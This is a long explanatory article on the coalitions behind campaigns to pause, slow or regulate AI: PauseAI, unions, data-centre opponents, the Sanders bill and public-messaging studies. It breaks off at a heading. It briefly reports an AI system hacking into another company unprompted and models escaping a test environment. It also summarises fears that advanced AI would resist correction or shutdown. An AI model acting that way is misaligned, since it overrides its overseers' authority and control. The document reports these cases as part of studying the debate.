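# Broad Coalitions and Suspected Motives in Campaigns to Pause or Regulate AI

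## What the campaigns demand and who takes part

Advocacy groups, unions, researchers, religious bodies and some politicians campaign to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) or bring it under legal control. Their campaigns first drew wide attention in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2026, the campaigns had reached the courts and the contest for US Senate leadership.

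The people who take part have different worries about AI. In November 2026 John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader to ask for their plans on AI. In one paragraph of the letter, he mentioned young people who cannot get a first job, families' energy bills, farmers' water and experts' warnings of a catastrophe (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

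### Existential risk

The most far-reaching of these fears concerns existential risk, the risk that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or to a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on its tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand the result. Some researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the technique, fear that training could produce a system far more capable than people, with aims that nobody intended. Whatever its aims, such a system would have reason to gather money and computing power to pursue them, and to resist correction or shutdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that firms may be close to automating AI research itself,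 and that capabilities could then quickly advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

Campaigners can point to incidents such as one in July 2026, when an OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own, as Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This is evidence that AI systems can break into places they aren't authorized to enter. People still disagree about whether much stronger systems would do so on a scale that humanity could not survive.

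### What each demand would stop

A pause is a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, by law, treaty or agreement. PauseAI, a protest group listed in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, wants developers to stop training the most capable general-purpose systems for a time. Training is the long, expensive computation that produces a new model, so this pause would block the next generation of systems but let people keep using the current one. Other campaigners ask for a slowdown, which is a vaguer demand. Team Human's 2026 petition, *#TeamHuman*, calls for governments to track the specialised chips that training requires and for an international AI watchdog like the one that checks compliance with nuclear rules.

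A conditional pause is a promise by a company or a country to stop if all its rivals stop too. The promise has no immediate effect and may never have one, because a single holdout releases everyone else. Such promises are attractive because, as *Pacing the Frontier* describes, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field, but they did not promise to stop themselves. Without such tools, no company could check that its rivals were keeping a conditional promise.

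Licensing and testing rules apply to individual models. A licensing rule requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a system, while a testing rule requires someone to examine the system first. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on a bill that two Republican senators and a Democrat were negotiating in September 2026. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Chris Van Hollen, one of the two candidates for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation and legal liability for developers, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. The laws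 that California, New York and Illinois have already passed centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so they mostly require disclosure. In his letter, Hickenlooper made one much stronger suggestion, that his party consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Such a ban would end a whole line of research and comes close to a pause.

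A data-centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building new data centres, the large computer installations that train and run AI models. People sometimes confuse it with a pause on AI development, but companies under a moratorium could still train more powerful models in their existing buildings or abroad. A pause could still allow them to build data centres to serve existing models to more customers. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium, but the issue does not divide neatly along party lines. *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), Mint Research's digest of reporting by the news site Axios, describes a Republican nominee in Pennsylvania as supporting a halt. It also reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign arm privately warned AI companies that anger over data centres threatened the party's seat in Ohio.

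Workplace and child-safety rules restrict particular uses of AI rather than its development. For example, a rule might forbid studios from replacing actors with digital copies, or companies from offering children chatbots that pose as friends.

### The camps

AI safety groups put existential risk, or at least catastrophe, first. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, two American nonprofits, organise public statements and publish newsletters. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is a network of local groups that hold small demonstrations outside AI companies' offices. ControlAI, an offshoot of an AI start-up, lobbies rather than demonstrates, and persuaded British members of parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. Stop AI, the most radical, practises civil disobedience, and in February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters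 for blocking OpenAI's doors. Transformer describes these groups as quarrelsome. PauseAI says Stop AI's founders left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them break the law.

Many people in this camp come from effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford University at the end of the 2000s. Its followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of their early effort went to global poverty and animal welfare. A large part of the movement later turned to existential risk, reasoning that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in the risk would be very valuable. The movement supplies much of the money for AI safety work, but it does not control the protest groups. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch and has a background in effective altruism,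 has become increasingly critical of it, and a Stop AI protester interrupted one of its conferences to call a speaker a murderer.

A second camp objects to the harms AI systems already cause, typically through biased algorithms, surveillance and wrongful arrests. Some of its members regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these harms. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* recalls Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who exposed biases in AI systems. The line between this camp and AI safety is not always clear. Émile Torres, one of the best-known critics of both effective altruism and AI safety, has also been one of the most prominent supporters of Stop AI.

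Unions became involved through contract disputes. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly over AI-generated scripts and over studios' open talk of scanning actors' likenesses for permanent reuse. Environmental and neighbourhood groups became involved through planning disputes, opposing data centres because of their water and electricity use. Data Center Watch, a monitoring project, found a "sharp escalation" in such activism in the spring of 2025. Child-safety groups such as the Heat Initiative had campaigned against social media and phone companies before they turned to chatbots. Religious bodies appeal to human dignity. Pope Leo XIV devoted an encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, to protecting the human person in the age of AI (Center for AI Safety, 2026).

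*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsers from several of these camps, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Ekō, a consumer campaign group that also endorsed it, collects public signatures for a declaration on its own page, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*. That page lists national security, civil liberties, childhood, faith and family among the things under threat, and its demands include a ban on superintelligence, AI that would outdo people at practically every mental task.

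### Opponents, and the fight over state laws

Much of the technology industry and the administration of President Donald Trump oppose the campaigns. The leading opponent in 2025 was David Sacks, an investor whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) placed him and two other White House officials among the "accelerationists", who believe that rapid development brings the greatest benefit and that heavy regulation does more harm than good. The administration also argues that the United States is in a race with China and other rivals, and that regulation slows it down.

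The AI industry is not fully united. By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies had said they would support slowing down to let safety work catch up, but they have sometimes preferred voluntary commitments to binding ones. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety practices that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed on with Trump in September.

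The longest-running dispute is over federal preemption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress had passed no general AI law, so the states wrote their own, and technology companies asked the federal government to override them. In the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (a freeze on legislation, not on AI). The proposal had many opponents because it would have overridden rules on many subjects. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* argues that a version aimed only at laws against extreme risks would probably have passed. On that view, AI safety groups won because stronger allies happened to want the same thing.

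A second attempt, as part of a defence bill, failed that December. Trump then signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Because a president cannot cancel state laws by decree, the order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatens states that have "onerous" ones with the loss of some broadband funding, and tells officials to draft a preemption law for Congress. The White House's stated reason is that fifty different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states force "ideological bias" into AI models. The draft law was to spare state rules on child safety and, for the most part, on data-centre infrastructure. Those exceptions protect what two of the camps care about most but not the laws the safety groups favour most, which could divide the coalition,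 whether or not the White House intended that.

Preemption has since become a bargaining chip. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state laws. After winning both houses of Congress in November 2026, the Democrats planned many bills on AI and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), though Trump can veto them.

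### From the pause letter to the lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute published the first of the big appeals, an open letter, in March 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none paused. Bengio, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, along with thousands of others. The reasons were mixed from the start, as the letter warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilisation.

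In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that cited only the risk of extinction from AI and said that reducing it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads gave up little by signing, since the statement did not call on anyone to stop anything.

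The superintelligence statement of October 2025, again from the Future of Life Institute, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It cited concerns about economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security and extinction. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The institute soon counted more than 65,000 names.

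Team Human, which began in autumn 2026, recruits through YouTube. Its pledge states that AI is moving faster than our ability to control it and calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The creators who signed it have a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Some creators gave their reasons on the Team Human page. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited AI models that had escaped a test environment and hacked a company. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. Lindsay Nikole wrote that she signed to protect the environment and also worried about critical thinking and creativity.

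On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco and asked the court to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs were the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. According to Swenson, they rely on a California law against unfair competition and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. They also allege that they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline. The complaint also raises the older fear that companies may permanently lose control of their systems.

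Nikole signed out of concern for the environment, but the sentence she signed is about control. Critics find this kind of mismatch suspicious, while supporters find it ordinary. Her case raises the questions of whether people with different reasons can campaign together honestly, and whether suspicion about their motives makes others less likely to believe or support them.

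## How groups with different reasons support one demand

Nikole and the petition's organisers could be allies in more than one sense. People may want the same policy for different reasons. They may want different policies and agree to support each other's. Or they may use the same word for different things without noticing. The list of signatures looks the same in each case, but different pressures would break each alliance.

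### Shared demands, trades and conflationary alliances

People who share a demand can want the same policy for different reasons. A parent who worries about a child's job prospects and a researcher who worries about extinction can both want companies to stop training larger models. Neither has to accept the other's reason or hide their own. The alliance lasts as long as each member thinks the policy would help, so disagreements over the policy's details can weaken it. Partial success can also weaken it, because someone who opposed a data centre over its noise can stop campaigning once the developer withdraws.

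In a trade, which political scientists call logrolling, each group supports something it would not otherwise have campaigned for in return for help with what it wants. The groups know that they disagree, and the trade works if each can accept what it has to support and keeps its side of the deal. An environmental group can accept a clause requiring union labour without giving up much, but a construction union can hardly accept a ban on construction. If the votes happen at different times, a group that already has what it wanted may not turn up for its partner's vote.

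The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023) coined the term "conflationary alliance" in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* to describe a group held together by a word its members use in different senses. Over about ten years, he asked dozens of people who said they were conscious what they meant by it. He recalled seventeen different answers, ranging from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to the sense of balance, and most people seemed surprised to hear what others had said. Nearly all of them valued consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Critch concluded that such an alliance grows "because of the confusion of meanings, not in spite of it". A precise definition would split it into factions, so its members resist definitions, deliberately or out of habit.

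Critch took few notes and reported the interviews from memory, so they are weak evidence about how people use the word "consciousness", but the concept of a conflationary alliance is still useful. He suggested, without arguing the point, that "safety" and "alignment" might be conflated in the same way. One way to test whether an alliance is conflationary is to tell its members what the others mean. An alliance based on a shared demand or a trade should survive this, while a conflationary one should shrink. Most of the AI campaigns of 2026 are mixtures of these types.

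### The London and San Francisco protests

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a group only a few months old, marched together past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Frieda Lurken, who also helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, founded Pull the Plug. The group concentrates on the harms AI already causes and wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and then decide, to have binding authority over how AI develops. About 300 people attended at the peak, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a closing discussion session. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

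The speakers raised a wide range of concerns. PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk, and its organising director, Irina Tavera, also talked about autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Many marchers brought up data centres and water.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". It was less clear what slowing down meant. For PauseAI, it means companies stop training the most capable models. One musician on the march wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected to companies scraping their work, but a law protecting that work would still let the companies train larger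 models on other data.

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, considered Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but he kept the two brands distinct by giving PauseAI its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing frontier development. People could therefore find out which group stood for what, and PauseAI did not have to defend citizens' assemblies. Some supporters were still unhappy. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who came because of existential risk, disliked most of the speeches.

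Three weeks later, on 21 March, about 200 people joined "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco. Earlier AI safety protests in the United States had drawn closer to 25. The head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, built the protest on one demand, a conditional pause, which he thought the leaders and employees of AI companies could support. He said he had not tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. The previous September, he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, had spent two and a half weeks on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind, demanding that Google promise to stop releasing models if everyone else stopped too. Google did not make that promise. But four months later, when a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, he replied "I think so". Trazzi, who regards the strike as a success, aimed the San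 Francisco march at Anthropic's staff.

People supported the same demand for different reasons. Several speakers in San Francisco talked about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. The demand was also not very detailed. Understanding AI observes that Trazzi's campaign has helped bring more supporters together by not addressing what a pause would involve in practice, since they might well disagree about it. So even this campaign blurred its supporters' differences a little, which would start to matter if a company asked exactly what it had to stop doing.

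Little can be concluded from the two turnouts, since the cities and the organisers were different. The marches also had different aims. London's organisers wanted to show that many kinds of people were worried, and a vague slogan is good enough for that. Trazzi wanted employees to take a request to their bosses, which is easier if the request fits into a sentence.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

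On 25 March 2026, four days after the San Francisco protest, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill designed to appeal to nearly all the camps. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The operative clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, also covers upgrades and keeps the ban in place until a later law "expressly terminates the moratorium". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

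The sponsors presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. This blurs the difference between a data-centre moratorium and a pause in AI development.

Nat Purser, a policy advocate who criticised the bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, lists what Congress would have to enact before building could resume. The conditions include government review of AI products before release, policies to prevent job displacement, protection against higher electricity rates, a community veto over data centres, an end to subsidies for them and a requirement to use union labour. The bill would write a trade into law, in which each group gets an item and the construction ban is supposed to stay until all the items have passed. This deals with the problem of partners who leave early,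 but the protection is only political, because a later Congress could end the moratorium with a much weaker law if enough of the coalition had lost interest.

Purser calls the bill's list of demands a "progressive policy grab bag" and argues that tying so many problems to one solution makes it less likely that Congress will solve any of them. The bill would also restrict exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable rules, so American labour and environmental demands would become conditions of trade in chips. A reader of the article replied that the bill is useful for building a coalition, because people who joined over the environment or jobs hear about the wider risks from someone who takes their worries seriously. The reader compared this to the campaign for more housing, in which property developers and socialists work together despite disliking each other.

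The reader has the stronger argument for 2026. Republicans controlled Congress and the White House when Sanders announced the bill, and Understanding AI quotes a forecaster who put its chance of passing at "less than zero". The bill could still serve as a rallying point. Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, said those behind the proposal were getting at "the real concern people have". Purser's criticism would matter more if the bill came close to becoming law, because somebody would then have to decide which conditions to drop.

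### The Pro-Human Declaration and Coalition

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* covers even more issues than the bill but commits its signatories to much less. Hardin (2026) reports in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the declaration's backers drafted it in a series of workshops, ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it on 4 March. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed it, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Yoshua Bengio.

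The declaration has 33 principles, some of them specific enough to turn into law. One repeats the prohibition called for in the 2025 superintelligence statement, and another calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Others address the concerns of child-safety groups, religious conservatives worried about family bonds, and civil libertarians. These principles resemble a trade in which each group contributes a few demands. Other principles are so vague that agreement on them means little. The declaration says AI development should create "authentic value" and that its benefits "should be shared broadly", which a union official could take to mean higher wages and a conservative to mean cheaper products. The label "pro-human" is the vaguest of all, since hardly anyone would call themselves anti-human.

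The signatories agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, so the American Federation of Teachers' signature does not show that the union wants to ban AI systems that improve themselves. The text also has no principle about data centres, electricity or water. Whatever the reason for the omission, it meant that the signatories did not have to agree on the issue that most sharply divides the unions among them.

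The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a standing organisation of more than 50 groups. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty, and its members range from AI Safety Asia to the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank. It coordinates policy work, develops campaign messages, cooperates with countries other than the United States and China, and plans an alternative set of AI technologies that would be "safe, open, and fair". Its listed work does not include a pause. An organisation that wants to build better AI and a protest group that wants to halt the most advanced AI can both call themselves pro-human and cooperate on liability or child safety, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what a new, well-governed AI company should be allowed to train.

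### Why unions disagree about data centres

Some union members get work from data centres, while others think the centres power machines that will replace them. Union officials estimate that data centres supply at least 40% of the hours worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by a Washington branch of the electricians' union (Levy, 2026, *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*). Jamie Brown, co-president of National Nurses United, says hospital executives use AI to push unsafe staffing levels and to replace nurses' clinical judgment.

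Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that about half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders in April when he called for his moratorium, but only two, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, explicitly supported a slowdown. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, also attended but later said, "We did not call for the moratorium." She explained that her union wanted safeguards and was deferring to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The electricians' union had meanwhile urged its members to lobby Congress against any such ban.

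At its convention in June, the AFL-CIO resolved that union labour should build the data centres, that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs, and that workers need protection from AI in the workplace. State leaders at the convention made clear to Axios that they did not support the moratorium (*Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*). The federation could stay united because its resolution covered how to build data centres without addressing whether to build fewer of them.

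Unions in Maine supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centres but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). The Maine House Democrats said the amended bill set a threshold of 20 megawatts and would have stopped state and local authorities from approving such data centres until November 2027. Jason Shedlock, the president of the state's building trades council, complained that the bill had become a "partisan litmus test". He also resented lawmakers dismissing construction jobs as temporary, since a career in construction is a series of temporary jobs.

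Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in April. She objected that it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill, according to the Associated Press' *Nation's first state moratorium on data centers vetoed by Maine's governor* (2026). An attempt to override the veto failed in the state House, where the vote was 72 to 65 and 101 votes were needed, Common Dreams reported. Mills and the unions were both worried about jobs, but her explanation does not show that the unions' withdrawal was the deciding factor in her veto.

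Legislators elsewhere have tried to win union support. In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to a bill imposing clean-energy requirements on data centres. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she told Plautz, but a labour coalition still thought the bill would drive construction into neighbouring states, and she withdrew it. In New Jersey, lawmakers quickly advanced a bill that makes tax breaks for data centres conditional on wage or labour standards. These cases suggest that unions will negotiate over the terms of construction but not its volume, so adding labour clauses to a moratorium is unlikely to win their support.

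### Overhyped or too powerful

Some opponents of AI think companies exaggerate what it can do, while safety advocates worry because it can do so much. Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about workers and technology, told Understanding AI that many people in the labour movement regard AI as the latest kind of automation and surveillance. He said that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Others go further and treat warnings of extinction as part of the industry's advertising.

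Campaigners who call AI a bubble and safety advocates who fear superintelligence can vote for the same moratorium, but they would struggle to agree on a public explanation for it. The first group expects demand for data centres to collapse, while the second expects the AI systems running in them to improve. The safety advocates have the stronger case about capabilities. The OpenAI system that hacked into another company in July 2026 was dangerous because of its abilities, which marketing could not have produced. That doesn't establish that AI threatens humanity's survival, and workers can lose their jobs even to a mediocre chatbot if their employers believe the sales pitch.

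Elections have exposed another division. In a North Carolina congressional primary in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson supported the incumbent, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's best-known AI safety bill, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, once Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff. These candidates disagree about much besides AI, so the contests mainly show that people can share a demand on one subject without agreeing on enough to form a political party. There has also been cooperation, such as the actors' union's endorsement of Wiener's bill in 2024. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the group Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed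 to safety regulation.

### What data-centre moratoria achieve

The local campaigns have been much larger than the AI safety protests. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar data centre reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred of them spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. One organiser described a crowd of goths in baggy trousers and grandmothers with walkers. The township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the project's backers withdrew. In Saline, also in Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began within weeks, according to Fortune (2026).

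Counts of these victories differ because some include delays as well as cancellations. Cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and more than 20 followed in the first three months of 2026. Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) reported that Data Center Watch, which counts both, found 75 projects worth about $130 billion blocked or delayed in that quarter, and 833 active opposition groups. Cancellations are the better measure of what the campaigns have stopped for good. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. That is less than 5% of the 106 gigawatts that analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

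Governments have followed the protesters. Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reported that in July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, a one-year ban on building data centres of 50 megawatts or more. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted 54 local moratoria that month, according to S&P Global, while Brookings put the number of localities at 100 or more.

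Andy Masley, a blogger who is worried about advanced AI and also known for correcting misconceptions about data centres, doubts that blocking data centres locally makes AI safer. He argues that training needs little more than power and empty land, which the United States has plenty of, so a company that meets resistance in one county can build in another. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by five to ten hours, even if none of the blocked data centres were built elsewhere. The most advanced training takes place at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one. Moratoria would then mostly restrict the computing power used to run existing models for the public. People would pay more for AI or get less of it, while companies kept training the systems he fears.

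Some evidence suggests that projects do move. A developer withdrew a plan for Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles away. Asterisk cites Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 while building continued in the surrounding region. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, uses the same reasoning to defend his members' work. If the union backed a moratorium, he told Levy, "the data centers would still be getting built".

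Masley also worries that voters may come to see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI, and that a politician who has backed one can claim to have dealt with the subject. Anyone who then proposed regulating the models themselves would be asking for a second AI law. He makes one large exception for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy.

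Supporters of moratoria reply that they want leverage. They argue that companies eager to build will accept rules they would otherwise fight, and that a ban gives scattered local groups a shared demand. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) describes the local protests as the working-class coalition that many on the left have long hoped for, with a moratorium as its immediate demand. According to OtherWords, hundreds of organisations have joined a new Stop Data Centers Coalition that seeks a national ban. On this view, Narayanan's hours are irrelevant because supporters never expected the delay itself to achieve their aims.

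The campaigns have leverage, but so far it has mostly produced rules about buildings. New York's ban is to last until the state sets standards for responsible data-centre development, which need not affect what companies train inside. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had long courted the industry, paused new grid connections until an audit is complete. To win rules on AI models as well, the safety groups would need neighbours and environmentalists to keep campaigning after their own complaints had been met, which is when shared demands tend to fail. The Sanders bill would link data-centre rules to rules on AI models, but only at the national level.

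Leverage also depends on companies needing new data centres. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) notes that Chinese laboratories are finding ways to make leading models smaller and cheaper to run, and that Apple and Google already support models that run on a phone. If much of the computing moves to people's own devices, the threat to withhold a building permit will put less pressure on companies.

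## Which arguments about AI move the public

A coalition with many worries about AI has to decide which ones to campaign on. Since 2024, academics and campaigners have tested different arguments on thousands of people. Their studies use different measures, and an argument that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Agreement, worry, policy support and action

Surveys can measure whether people agree with a claim, how much something worries them, whether they support a policy, or what they would do about it. Many people agree with warnings of extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in July 2023. Many also support drastic measures against the risk. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters by the backers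 of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until certain conditions are met, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and extinction comes last when researchers ask what would make people act.

Worry about AI does not always lead to political action. Seven in ten people in Britain worry about AI's economic effects, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which drew on focus groups, found that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

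Action is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers usually ask people what they intend to do, but more people promise to sign a petition than sign one. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) used a stricter method. It recorded how much participants supported a petition, then showed them the real one, which they could sign by entering a name and email address. Signing still takes much less effort than sitting in a planning meeting until two in the morning, as the residents of Howell Township did.

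### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The focus groups informed a project by the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk. The team takes existential risk seriously but thought warnings about it had failed to produce a mass movement, so it wanted to find concerns that would. It hoped public anger about everyday harms would lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks.

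On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 short messages it had written, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages on each, and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

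Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and existential risk was the least effective theme overall. It ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality appealed most to those aged 25 to 34, while the weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

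The test had no control group, so it can rank the messages but cannot show how much any of them would achieve. People had to pick a best and a worst message on every screen, so something would finish last even if all 18 were highly effective, and the winner might still move hardly anyone. The ranking also depends on the wording of a few sentences. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Without it, people chose the other two mental-health messages as best and worst about equally often. The existential risk theme might also have done better with three different messages, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

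Children do well as a theme, perhaps partly because people can point to well-known cases, which they can't yet do for human extinction. In the focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction warnings: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also suggest that much of the population may be unable to engage with the message at all, which seems too strong.

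In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, spoke and answered questions at Harvard for about an hour. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from a few wide brackets; the mean rose by only six percentage points. But of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it.

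The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. The study also measured belief rather than action. Still, it suggests that some newcomers will accept the argument if they spend an hour on it. People look at a campaign leaflet for only a few seconds, which is closer to the conditions of the Seismic test.

### The Social Change Lab trial

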